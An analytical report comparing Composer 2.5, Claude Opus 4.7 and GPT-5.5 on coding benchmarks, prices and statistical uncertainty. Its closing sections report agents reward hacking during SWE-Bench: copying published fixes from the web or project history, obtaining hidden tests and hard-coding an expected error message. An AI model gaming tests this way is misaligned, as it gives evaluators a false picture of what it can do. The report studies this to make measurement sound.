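# Composer 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.7: coding benchmark scores and price

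## The models and the claim made at launch

Composer 2.5 is an AI model that writes and edits software. Cursor, a San Francisco company that makes a code editor with AI built in, released it on 18 May 2026. Cursor claimed that it scored close to Claude Opus 4.7, then the strongest model Anthropic sold to the general public, on three coding benchmarks (fixed sets of graded programming tasks) for a fraction of the cost. Its list price was a tenth of Opus 4.7's. Cursor also compared Composer 2.5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had the same input price as Opus 4.7.

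The scores below come from *Composer*, Cursor's page for the model. The rivals' prices come from Anthropic and from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). Prices are per million tokens, which are units of text often shorter than a word. "Effort" is a setting for how much a model reasons, and on CursorBench each rival has one score at its highest effort and one at its default.

| Model | SWE-Bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | CursorBench 3.1 | Input price per million tokens |
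|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | 79.8% | 69.3% | 63.2% | $0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.5% | 69.4% | 64.8% at max effort; 61.6% at extra high (default) | $5.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 82.7% | 64.3% at extra high effort; 59.2% at medium (default) | $5.00 |

SWE-Bench Multilingual consists mostly of bugs to fix in open-source projects written in several programming languages. Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of command-line tasks. Cursor built CursorBench from its own engineers' coding sessions and keeps the tasks private.

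The claim that Composer 2.5 nearly equals Opus 4.7 fits these numbers well. Composer 2.5 is 0.7 points behind on SWE-Bench Multilingual and 0.1 behind on Terminal-Bench. On CursorBench it scores 1.6 points below Opus 4.7 at one effort setting and 1.6 above it at the other. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is much more mixed. Composer 2.5 leads by two points on SWE-Bench Multilingual but trails by more than 13 on Terminal-Bench. Some press coverage blurred this difference. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* cited SWE-Bench Multilingual and CursorBench for the match, the two benchmarks where GPT-5.5 has no large lead.

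Cursor serves Composer 2.5 in two variants, standard and Fast, which Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes as equally intelligent. The tenfold price gap with Opus 4.7 applies only to the standard variant. Fast is the default and costs $3.00 per million input tokens, three fifths of Opus 4.7's input price.

The scores also come from different testers. Cursor ran CursorBench itself, but says it used its rivals' reported figures for the two public benchmarks. GPT-5.5's SWE-Bench Multilingual score is probably an exception, because a footnote in *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor's post about a later model, attributes that score to Cursor's own run. The table therefore combines results from at least three companies, each with its own test set-up, so gaps of a tenth of a point or even a whole point mean little.

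### Cursor and the Composer line

The startup Anysphere created Cursor's assistant in 2023. VentureBeat reported in March 2026 that Anysphere was valued at $29.3 billion. For most of its history, the assistant ran on other companies' models. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the AI newsletter *The Batch*, Cursor sold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models long before it developed its own. It continued to sell them afterwards. Cursor therefore competes with Opus 4.7 and resells it, and customers can choose between Opus 4.7 and Composer 2.5 in the same program.

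The first Composer appeared in October 2025. Cursor advertised it mainly for speed. The programmer and blogger Willison reported in *Composer* that he could find no way to access it except through Cursor. Composer 1.5 followed in February 2026 at $3.50 per million input tokens, and Composer 2 in March at $0.50, so the low price predates Composer 2.5. In May, Composer 2.5 scored closer to the expensive models than earlier versions had.

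Composer 2.5 and Composer 2 are both built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot has published the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, for others to build on. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) gives its size as 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time. This design, a mixture of experts, sends each token through a small part of the network, which makes a very large model cheaper to run. After reports that Composer 2 ran on Kimi K2.5, Moonshot confirmed its role on 20 March 2026 and described the arrangement as an authorised commercial partnership through the hosting company Fireworks AI (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026).

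Cursor's own contribution is the additional training. For Composer 2, it trained Kimi K2.5 further on a large body of code, then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts coding tasks in simulated Cursor sessions and the training reinforces whatever led to good results. For Composer 2.5, Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks. In one type, an agent deletes a feature from a working program and the model has to rebuild it. Cursor also added short written hints at the points where an attempt had gone wrong.

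Cursor says 85% of the computing power behind Composer 2.5 went into this added training. Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 share the same base, so the difference in their scores shows the training's effect. Composer 2 scored 73.7% on SWE-Bench Multilingual, 61.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 52.2% on CursorBench 3.1. About two months later, Composer 2.5 scored six to eleven points higher on each.

### The two rivals, and where each model runs

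Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, according to its *Claude Opus 4.7*. It is a general model that Anthropic promoted above all for software engineering, but also for financial analysis, documents and presentations, and reading detailed images. Opus 4.7 was the most capable model that an ordinary developer could buy from Anthropic. The company had given its most capable model overall, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a selected group of technology and cybersecurity companies, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* reported.

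OpenAI released GPT-5.5 a week later, on 23 April. It is also a general model, pitched for online research, data analysis and spreadsheets as well as code. OpenAI offered it first in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, and a day later through its API.

An API (application programming interface) lets companies send requests to a model from their own software and pay by the token. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both have one, so anyone can build a product on them or test them with their own software. Composer 2.5 was available only inside Cursor, through the desktop editor, the web, a terminal program, a phone, or a kit for building agents on top of it. On 1 June it also became available in a terminal tool from Elon Musk's company xAI, according to *Composer 2.5 Launches in Grok Build, Targets Coding Market* (Hisokawa, 2026). xAI offered it there as a free trial (xAI, *Composer 2.5*).

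This difference in access affects all the evidence about the two models. A tester can run Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's software, in Cursor's or in a neutral program, and see how much of the result is due to the model. This is hard to do with Composer 2.5, because its scores are nearly always for the model together with Cursor's software, and Cursor trained the model in that same software. This is no drawback for a developer who already works in Cursor, since they would be buying the combination. It is more of a problem for anyone who wants to know which model is better on its own.

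### Terms

Six terms recur in any comparison of this kind.

- A *coding agent* is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop until it judges a task done. Asked to repair a failing test, for instance, it opens the relevant file, changes a function, runs the test, reads the new error and tries again.
- The *harness* is the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions and context. Anthropic ran Opus 4.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in a harness called Terminus-2, whereas a developer might use the same model in Claude Code, which is Anthropic's own harness, or in Cursor.
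- An *effort setting* controls how much a model reasons before and between actions, usually on a scale from low through medium, high and extra high ("xhigh") to max. Moving GPT-5.5 from medium to extra high raised its CursorBench score from 59.2% to 64.3%.
- A *token* is the unit of text by which providers measure and bill the use of a model. Composer 2.5 can take in 200,000 tokens at once, according to Cursor's *Composer 2.5*; at list price that much input costs 10 cents with the standard variant and a dollar with Opus 4.7.
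- *Cached input* is text that the agent has already sent earlier in a session, which providers bill at a reduced rate when it is reused. Anthropic charges $0.50 per million tokens for it with Opus 4.7, where fresh input costs $5.
- *Pass@1* is the share of tasks that an agent solves on a single attempt, often averaged over several runs. Anthropic averaged its Terminal-Bench result over five attempts per task, so a task that Opus 4.7 solved in three of the five would count as 0.6 of a success.

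Companies split text into tokens in different ways, and the method can change from one model to the next. Anthropic warned that the same text could produce up to 1.35 times as many tokens in Opus 4.7 as in Opus 4.6. The default effort also depends on the product. Cursor's launch table lists extra high as the default for Opus 4.7, which is also the default in Claude Code, but the default in Anthropic's API is high.

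### What has become of the models

Anthropic has released three Opus models since Opus 4.7, namely Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic says Opus 5 can nearly match its top-performing model*, reported the release of Opus 5 on 24 July. The release dates of the other two can be estimated from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, which gives earliest retirement dates for Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 exactly a year after their release. The same rule would put the release of Opus 4.8 at 28 May, ten days after Composer 2.5, and Opus 5.5 at 22 September. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* lists the newest Opus at $4 per million input tokens, which is eight times the price of standard Composer 2.5, whereas Opus 4.7 was ten times the price.

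On 8 July, Cursor released Grok 4.5, which it had trained jointly with SpaceXAI, the new name of Musk's AI company. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the model was available in Cursor on all plans from the first day. Grok 4.5 is broader than Composer 2.5, with training data that covers scientific and office work as well as code, and it costs four times as much, at $2 per million input tokens. When Cursor published results for CursorBench 3.2 that summer, Composer 2.5 scored 56.1%, against 70.0% for Opus 5 at max effort and 66.7% for Grok 4.5 at high effort. Grok 4.5's score is somewhat inflated because its training data accidentally included an old copy of Cursor's own codebase, though Cursor could not determine by how much.

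In April, a month before Composer 2.5 came out, SpaceX secured the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion. The purchase took effect on 14 August, according to Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026). On 30 November, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that Cursor was now called Grok Build. xAI's terminal tool already had that name. According to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026), the editor and the terminal tool now share the brand and Cursor's harness. "Cursor" in a test from mid-2026 therefore refers to the editor now sold as Grok Build.

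The new owner still offers rival models. OpenAI announced in August that it would cut off Cursor's access to its models, but Constantin (2026) reported on 3 December, in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*, that OpenAI had reversed that decision under a new deal with SpaceX.

Composer 2.5 and Opus 4.7 are both still on sale. When Cursor launched Grok 4.5, it promised to keep offering Composer 2.5 and to release more models of that size. Cursor's *Models & Pricing* still lists the standard variant at $0.50, alongside Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, and even the cheapest paid plan, at $8 a month, includes Composer 2.5. Anthropic lists Opus 4.7 as active and will not retire it before 16 April 2027, though it has advised users to move to a newer Opus. Cursor still sells Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at $5 per million input tokens, but it now hides both by default.

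## Scores on the two public benchmarks

Two of the three benchmarks in Cursor's launch table are public, so anyone can read the tasks and the grading method. Composer 2.5 scored 0.7 and 0.1 points below Opus 4.7 on these two, but the gaps are too small to be meaningful because a different harness or luck can change a score by more than that. GPT-5.5's 13.4-point lead on Terminal-Bench is probably real, although it amounts to only about 12 tasks.

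### SWE-Bench Multilingual

SWE-Bench Multilingual has 300 tasks from 42 projects in nine programming languages other than Python. Each task starts from a GitHub issue, usually a bug report. Kabir Khandpur built the benchmark with the team behind SWE-bench, an older test that uses only Python projects. By SWE-bench's count, 30 tasks are in C, 12 in C++, 43 in JavaScript and TypeScript combined, and between 42 and 44 in each of Go, Java, PHP, Ruby and Rust.

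Twelve of the tasks come from Redis, a database written in C, and they give a fair idea of the work. The agent receives an issue, with a median length of about 140 words, and a copy of the Redis code from before the fix. It works in a container, a closed-off environment with everything needed to build and run the program. According to EvalScope's *SWE-bench_Multilingual_Agentic*, the documentation for one program that runs the benchmark, the agent gets no hint about which file is at fault. It has to find the cause and edit the code. The fixes by Redis's own developers changed a median of 14 lines and one file.

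The grader then runs the project's own tests. One test that failed before the fix must now pass, and 13 that already passed must still pass. An agent that fixes the bug but breaks any of those 13 gets no credit for the task.

Khandpur checked the tasks by hand and removed issues that were too vague or whose tests would reject a correct solution, for example by demanding one particular error message. For each remaining task, Khandpur ran the tests with and without the developers' fix to confirm that the fix changed the result. This makes the grading fairly dependable, but it favours small, well-described repairs. The median fix is 10 lines long, and only one in twenty is longer than 110 lines. Khandpur acknowledges that real software work often needs much larger changes.

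When Khandpur first tried the benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, solved 43% of the tasks with a budget of $2.50 per task. It did best in Rust, at 58%, and worst in C and C++, at 29%. Composer 2.5, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 solve nearly twice as many tasks overall.

The fixes are public and date from 2025 or earlier, so a model may have seen them in training, and an agent can sometimes find them during the test. Anthropic screened Opus 4.7's results for signs of memorised answers and flagged some problems in its SWE-bench tests, which included the multilingual one. Opus 4.7 kept its margin over Opus 4.6 when Anthropic excluded those problems. But that check compares two Anthropic models, so it doesn't show whether memorisation helped Opus 4.7 more or less than it helped Composer 2.5.

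### Terminal-Bench 2.0

Terminal-Bench 2.0 covers a wider range of work. Its 89 tasks require an agent to type commands into a terminal, a text window for controlling a computer. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, the benchmark is a joint project of Stanford University and the Laude Institute, with contributions from nearly 100 developers. The tasks fall into 16 categories, including software engineering, security, scientific computing and games, according to *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026). Some resemble a developer's ordinary work, such as compiling code or configuring a system. Others are closer to puzzles, such as computing chess moves, which Cursor complained in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* is hardly typical software engineering.

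Each task has a written instruction, a container for the agent to work in, a set of test scripts and a reference solution, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). The test scripts inspect the container after the agent has finished, and the steps the agent took do not affect the result.

In the query-optimize task, for example, the agent has to improve a database query. It reads the instruction, works on the query in the terminal and stops when it judges the job done. Test scripts then check the result. In version 2.0, the instruction asked for a query in PostgreSQL but the tests expected one in Spark SQL, a different dialect, so an agent could follow the instruction exactly and still fail.

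The benchmark's maintainers corrected this in *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), along with faults in 27 other tasks. Nine tasks depended on outside resources that had changed since the benchmark's release. Eight gave the agent too little computing power or time for at least one valid solution to finish reliably. Most retested agents scored higher on the corrected version, and Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained the most, at 12.1%. Version 2.0 had also replaced a version with unreliable tasks. In *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor*, Merrill and Shaw (2025) gave the example of a task to download a YouTube video, which could work one day and fail the next because YouTube kept changing its defences against bots.

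The corrected version came out on 6 May 2026, twelve days before Composer 2.5, but Cursor reported its result on version 2.0. That was reasonable, since Anthropic and OpenAI had also published their figures on 2.0. All three scores therefore come from a test in which nearly a third of the tasks had a known fault.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 was also becoming easy for the best models. Its tasks were chosen to keep leading models below 50%, but GPT-5.5 passed 80% within six months of the benchmark's release. The first release of Terminal-Bench 3.0 has 74 harder tasks, and the best models solved about 34% of them.

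### Who ran each test

In a note under its launch table, Cursor attributes the rival models' public benchmark scores to their developers. For three of the four scores, that attribution is consistent with what the developers published about their tests.

| Model | SWE-Bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | Cursor | Cursor |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | Anthropic |
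| GPT-5.5 | Probably Cursor | OpenAI |

GPT-5.5's 77.8% on SWE-Bench Multilingual is probably the exception. Cursor's note includes it among the self-reported scores, but OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 has no score on that benchmark. OpenAI reported scores on SWE-Bench Pro, a different benchmark of GitHub issues, where GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% and Opus 4.7 scored 64.3%.

Anthropic and OpenAI also ran Terminal-Bench under different conditions. Anthropic used Terminus-2, the neutral harness that comes with the benchmark, and switched off Opus 4.7's thinking, the separate reasoning a model can do before it acts. Anthropic let each task use up to three times the guaranteed computing resources. OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 at extra high effort in a research environment, and warns that results may differ slightly from the product's. Some of GPT-5.5's lead in Cursor's table could come from comparing it at its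 highest effort with Opus 4.7 without thinking.

Probably little of GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.7 comes from the harness. The Terminal-Bench team tested both models itself on the corrected version 2.1. With both in the Terminus-2 harness, GPT-5.5 scored 78.2% and Opus 4.7 scored 66.1%. With each in its own company's harness, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in Codex and Opus 4.7 scored 69.7% in Claude Code. The lead is 12 to 14 points either way. Composer 2.5 has no entry on that leaderboard, but Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company, tested it separately in *Cursor’s Composer 2.5* (2026).

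Cursor's launch post for Composer 2.5 doesn't explain how the company measured the model's scores. According to a footnote in *Introducing Composer 2*, Cursor tested the previous model on Terminal-Bench in Harbor, the benchmark's official testing program, with default settings, and averaged five runs. It probably did much the same for Composer 2.5 two months later. For SWE-Bench Multilingual, Cursor added only the words "please solve this github issue" before the issue text. For Terminal-Bench, it added instructions about where to put files and how to set up the environment. These may have helped a little, since the test scripts check what the agent leaves in the container.

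Cursor was fairly generous to its competitors both times. In March, it gave each rival the higher of its Terminal-Bench scores from the official leaderboard and Cursor's own run. In May, it mostly used the rivals' self-reported scores, which tend to be high.

### How far the harness moves a score

*Composer 2 Technical Report* (March 2026) contains the best evidence on this point. Cursor tested several other companies' models in its own harness and listed the results next to the developers' own figures. For the Anthropic models' Terminal-Bench scores, however, Cursor used the official leaderboard's results with Claude Code, so neither figure in those two rows comes from Cursor's harness.

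| Model | SWE-Bench Multilingual, run by Cursor | SWE-Bench Multilingual, developer's figure | Terminal-Bench 2.0, Cursor or leaderboard | Terminal-Bench 2.0, developer's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 75.8% | 77.8% | 58.0% (leaderboard) | 65.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 73.8% | 76.2% | 52.1% (leaderboard) | 59.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.8% | none | 66.5% | 75.1% |
| GLM-5 | 66.9% | 73.3% | 59.6% | 56.2% |
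| Kimi K2.5 | 65.1% | 73.0% | 47.3% | 50.8% |

The two figures for Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Multilingual differ by two points, the smallest difference on that benchmark but almost three times the gap between Composer 2.5 and Opus 4.7. For Kimi K2.5, the model on which Cursor built Composer, the difference is nearly eight points. On Terminal-Bench, the two figures for Opus 4.6 differ by 7.4 points, while Composer 2.5 and Opus 4.7 differ by 0.1.

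The harness accounts for only part of this. OpenAI's safety filters refused five of the Terminal-Bench tasks when Cursor tested GPT-5.4, and Cursor counted each refusal as a failure. Five tasks out of 89 are worth 5.6 points, so the refusals could account for up to two thirds of GPT-5.4's shortfall. Testers can also use different computing resources and effort settings.

Other groups have run into the same problem. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, found in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that GPT-5.4 did better in OpenAI's Codex than in a harness that offered only a terminal. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* reports a more extreme case. One of its baselines, GPT-5.5 in an unmodified Terminus-2, solved 21 of 36 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks, or 58.3%. OpenAI's figure for all 89 tasks is 24 points higher, although the researchers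 had chosen the 36 to match the full set in difficulty. Chance could easily shift a result on 36 tasks by eight points or so, but hardly by 24. The harness, the effort setting and the faulty tasks are all possible causes.

In Cursor's table, the developers' scores are higher than Cursor's own in every case except GLM-5 on Terminal-Bench. This affects the launch claim, which compares Composer 2.5 with Anthropic's own score for Opus 4.7. If Opus 4.7 scored two points lower in Cursor's harness, as Opus 4.6 did on SWE-Bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 would lead by 1.3 points instead of trailing by 0.7.

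That would not make Composer 2.5 the better model, because it has an advantage in the harness Cursor trained it in. A gap of a point or two could come from either the model or the harness.

The choice of Kimi K2.5 score also affects how much credit Cursor's training deserves. Composer 2 scored 73.7% on SWE-Bench Multilingual, which is 0.7 points above Moonshot's figure for Kimi K2.5 and 8.6 points above the result of Cursor's own run. Cursor took the less favorable view and described Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5 as performing similarly on this benchmark. Composer 2.5 beats Kimi K2.5 by 6.8 points using Moonshot's figure and 14.7 using Cursor's.

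### How large a gap chance can produce

Even with identical software and settings, two equally good models would rarely get exactly the same score. A benchmark is a sample of the tasks that its makers might have chosen, and a different sample would give a somewhat different result. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error. For a model that solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, it is:

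√(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

Composer 2.5 solved 79.8% of the 300 tasks on SWE-Bench Multilingual, with a standard error of √(0.798 × 0.202 / 300), or about 2.3 percentage points. It scored 0.7 points lower than Opus 4.7, a difference of about two tasks. Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks, so the standard error is larger, at 4.9 points.

The gap between two models' scores is less certain than either score because both scores can be off. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. The results for the launch table are below.

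| Comparison | Gap in points | Gap in tasks | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 over Composer 2.5, SWE-Bench Multilingual | 0.7 | 2 | 3.3 |
| Composer 2.5 over GPT-5.5, SWE-Bench Multilingual | 2.0 | 6 | 3.3 |
| Opus 4.7 over Composer 2.5, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.1 | less than 1 | 6.9 |
| GPT-5.5 over Composer 2.5, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 13.4 | 12 | 6.3 |

Statisticians commonly take a gap seriously once it reaches about two standard errors. Only GPT-5.5's lead on Terminal-Bench reaches that threshold, and only barely. If the two models were equally good at such tasks, a gap that large in either direction would occur about 3% of the time. The Terminal-Bench team's own runs do not include Composer 2.5, but GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 by a similar margin in them, which makes a fluke less likely. Composer 2.5's two-point lead over GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Multilingual could easily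 be due to chance.

The near-ties with Opus 4.7 on the two benchmarks are limited evidence that the models are equally good. The true differences that fit the data lie within about two standard errors of the measured ones. On SWE-Bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 could be anywhere from seven points worse to almost six points better. On Terminal-Bench, where the scores are 69.3% and 69.4%, the range extends more than 13 points in either direction, so its 89 tasks are too few to show that the models are equally good.

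Anthropic treats small gaps the same way. In a note to its later announcement of Opus 5.5, it put the standard error on a related benchmark, Terminal-Bench-Science, at 3.5 to 5 points per model, and called a one-point difference between its result and the public leaderboard's "within noise".

#### Repeated runs

The formula above assumes a single attempt at each task. Most testers make several, because an agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Anthropic made five attempts at each Terminal-Bench task, 445 in total, so each attempt counts for 0.22 points. The 0.1-point gap between Composer 2.5 and Opus 4.7 is less than half the value of one attempt. Cursor probably averaged several runs too, at least on SWE-Bench Multilingual, since 79.8% of the 300 tasks is 239.4 and a single run would give a whole number.

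Averaging repeated runs reduces the error from luck on individual attempts, but not the error from using a small set of tasks. If Composer 2.5 always solved some Terminal-Bench tasks and always failed the others, five runs would give identical results, and the standard error would stay at 4.9 points. If it had the same 69% chance on every task, five runs would cut the error to 2.2 points. Real agents are somewhere in between, since they nearly always solve some tasks, nearly always fail others and get mixed results on the rest. The errors in the table are therefore a little too large for averaged scores, but probably not by enough to change the conclusions about Opus 4.7.

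#### Paired comparison

A better method is a paired comparison, which is possible because both models attempted the same tasks. It counts only the tasks that one model solved and the other failed. If a benchmark happens to contain many hard tasks, both scores fall, but the gap between them changes less than either score does.

If, for example, Opus 4.7 solved 16 SWE-Bench Multilingual tasks that Composer 2.5 failed, and Composer 2.5 solved 14 that Opus 4.7 failed, the standard error of the gap would drop from 3.3 points to 1.8, which is still more than twice the gap. No pattern of single-run results could make a two-task gap convincing. Even if the models differed on only two tasks and Opus 4.7 solved both, chance alone would produce that result one time in four.

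A paired comparison could strengthen the case for GPT-5.5's lead. For example, a 12-task gap on Terminal-Bench could consist of 18 tasks that only GPT-5.5 solved and 6 that only Composer 2.5 solved. Equally good models would produce a split that lopsided about 2% of the time. If the same gap came from a split of 14 to 2, the probability would be below 1%. These splits are invented, because a real paired comparison needs the result for each task and Cursor's launch table has only totals.

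None of this statistical work accounts for the differences in harness. More runs or more tasks would give more precise scores for Composer 2.5 in Cursor's software and Opus 4.7 in Terminus-2, but would not show how the two models compare in the same software.

### The gain over Composer 2

The comparison between Composer 2.5 and its predecessor avoids much of this problem because Cursor ran both models in its own harness. That harness may have changed a little between March and May, but much less than it differs from Terminus-2.

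Composer 2.5 gained 6.1 points on SWE-Bench Multilingual, or about 18 tasks, and 7.6 points on Terminal-Bench, or about 7 tasks. By the same unpaired calculation as before, these gains are 1.8 and 1.1 standard errors, respectively. Neither would be conclusive alone, but together they are about two standard errors, and they also fit a steady trend.

| Model | Release | SWE-Bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
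|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 | October 2025 | 56.9% | 40.0% |
| Composer 1.5 | February 2026 | 65.9% | 47.9% |
| Composer 2 | March 2026 | 73.7% | 61.7% |
| Composer 2.5 | May 2026 | 79.8% | 69.3% |

Over seven months, Cursor's models gained about 23 points on SWE-Bench Multilingual (roughly 69 more tasks solved) and about 29 points on Terminal-Bench (roughly 26 more). These gains are too large to be due to chance.

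## Reruns with the published answers sealed off

SWE-Bench counts a task as solved if the tests pass, even if the agent copied the published answer. In June 2026 Cursor reran SWE-Bench Multilingual with the answers inaccessible, and Composer 2.5's score fell from 79.15% to 71.60%. Opus 4.7's score fell less. The two models had nearly tied in the launch table, but in the rerun Opus 4.7 led by seven points at its default effort and by nearly nine at max.

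### How an agent can find the answer

Every SWE-Bench task is a bug that a project's developers have already fixed in public. An agent may find the fix on GitHub if it has web access, or in its own container, where the copy of the project can include changes that the developers made after the bug report. Copying the fix passes the tests without showing that the model could have written it, which researchers call reward hacking.

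Anthropic checked Opus 4.7's results for memorised answers, which can occur when a model has seen the solutions during training (contamination). Looking up a fix during the test is a separate problem, because a model can do it without having memorised the fix.

Sometimes the test setup leads an agent to search for the published fix. One SWE-Bench Multilingual task comes from a 2019 issue in jq, a command-line tool for processing data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the version of jq installed in its container, but that version was released after the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent inferred that someone had already solved the problem and searched for the solution.

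In ordinary work, a developer might be glad to learn that a fix already exists, but NIST, the US standards agency, argues that a measurement loses its validity when a solution violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model understood. It adds that loopholes that allow this penalise models that keep closer to the intent of their instructions. The second point matters most here because the models differed widely in how much they gained from open access.

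### Cursor's audit of the work logs

The fullest evidence comes from Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, which Cursor published on 25 June 2026, according to *Cursor研究发现编程AI在基准测试中频繁“作弊”* on the Chinese technology site DoNews. The study first audited SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. Cursor built an agent to read work logs from Opus 4.8 running at max effort, one log per task, and judge whether Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known answer. The agent saw the task and the whole log, but not whether the attempt had passed.

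By the auditor's count, 63% of the successful solutions had retrieved an existing fix. In 57% of the logs, Opus 4.8 found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it found the fix in the project's bundled history. A few cases across the study were more blatant. One agent found a website with a copy of the benchmark, including the hidden tests and the reference solution. Another obtained the hidden tests and hard-coded the error message needed to pass them.

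Opus 4.8 depended on the answers less than the 63% suggests. It passed 87.1% of the tasks and retrieved the fix in 63% of those passes, which is about 55% of the benchmark, or roughly 400 tasks. When Cursor sealed off the answers, the score fell by 14.1 points, or about 100 tasks, so Opus 4.8 could apparently have solved about three quarters of those 400 tasks without help. These are estimates, since the auditor is a language model and can misread a log.

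Jain gives no such percentage for Composer 2.5, only an example in which the model found the developers' fix in the project's history and applied it directly.

### Standard and strict scores

Cursor then built a stricter test environment. It replaces the project's history with a single snapshot of the code before the agent starts, and restores the history only for grading. It also blocks internet access except to a list of package registries, the sites from which programs download libraries.

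These are the results on SWE-Bench Multilingual, in order of strict score.

| Model and effort | Standard | Strict | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, max | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Opus 4.8, extra high | 88.86% | 80.67% | 8.2 |
| Opus 4.7, max | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
| Opus 4.8, high | 83.09% | 79.26% | 3.8 |
| Opus 4.7, extra high | 83.74% | 78.60% | 5.1 |
| Opus 4.8, medium | 81.87% | 77.84% | 4.0 |
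| Opus 4.7, high | 81.42% | 77.75% | 3.7 |
| Opus 4.6, max | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |
| Opus 4.7, medium | 77.33% | 75.72% | 1.6 |
| Opus 4.6, high | 76.11% | 75.22% | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 77.30% | 74.70% | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| Opus 4.8, low | 79.51% | 74.36% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 75.30% | 74.20% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4, high | 76.80% | 73.30% | 3.5 |
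| Opus 4.7, low | 75.89% | 72.64% | 3.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |

Composer 2.5 ranks ninth of the 18 entries on the standard test and last on the strict one. Its standard score is close to the 79.8% that Cursor reported at launch, so it probably had the same open access in the launch test. The 79.8% is still the correct share of tasks whose tests passed, but the strict score of 71.6% is a better estimate of how often Composer 2.5 can fix an unfamiliar bug without finding a published answer.

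The unsealed results in the table also weaken the launch comparison. In Cursor's standard environment, Opus 4.7 scored 83.74% at extra high, its default effort in Cursor, and 84.80% at max, against the 80.5% that Anthropic reported. This is surprising because Opus 4.6 had scored lower in Cursor's tests than in Anthropic's. When Cursor ran both models, Composer 2.5 trailed Opus 4.7 by 4.6 points at the default effort. With the answers sealed, it trailed by 7.0 points at the default effort and 8.9 at max.

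Those two strict gaps are about 2.0 and 2.6 standard errors, by the same unpaired calculation as for the launch scores. They are much better evidence of a real difference between the models than the 0.7-point gap in the launch table. Composer 2.5's strict score is about a point below that of Opus 4.7 at low effort.

There is less reason to think Composer 2.5 relies on retrieved answers more than Opus 4.7 does. Its score fell only two or three points more than Opus 4.7's when the published answers were sealed off, a difference of seven to ten tasks. Composer 2.5 went from 1.4 points ahead of GPT-5.5 at extra high effort to 2.8 points behind it, but chance could explain either gap.

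The size of every drop depends on Cursor's set-up. Cursor used old copies of the benchmark's containers. SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed the later history from newer ones, so models can't find answers there, but they could still find them on the web. Jain also notes that the model attempted reward hacking more often when Cursor told it to keep working without stopping.

Cursor had no commercial reason to exaggerate the drop in its own model's score, but it did have an interest in the study's wider argument, because the study recommends private benchmarks and names CursorBench as an example.

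### SWE-Bench Pro

Composer 2.5's score fell much further on SWE-Bench Pro, from 74.7% to 54.0%. The drop of 20.7 points, or about 150 tasks, was the largest in the study. Opus 4.8 at max effort fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. The GPT models generally lost less than Opus 4.8 and Composer 2.5. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog that relies on another site's summary of the study, reports a loss of one point for GPT-5.5 and a largest GPT loss of 6.6 points. Cursor says it does not treat Composer 2.5's standard SWE-Bench Pro score as reliable.

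Cursor published no strict SWE-Bench Pro score for Opus 4.7, and the Opus 4.8 result is a poor substitute. On SWE-Bench Multilingual at max effort, Opus 4.8 lost twice as many points as Opus 4.7 when the answers were sealed off. The two models may also approach tests differently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, dated 28 May, describes hints that the model tends to reason about how its outputs will be graded, and calls this a trend worth watching.

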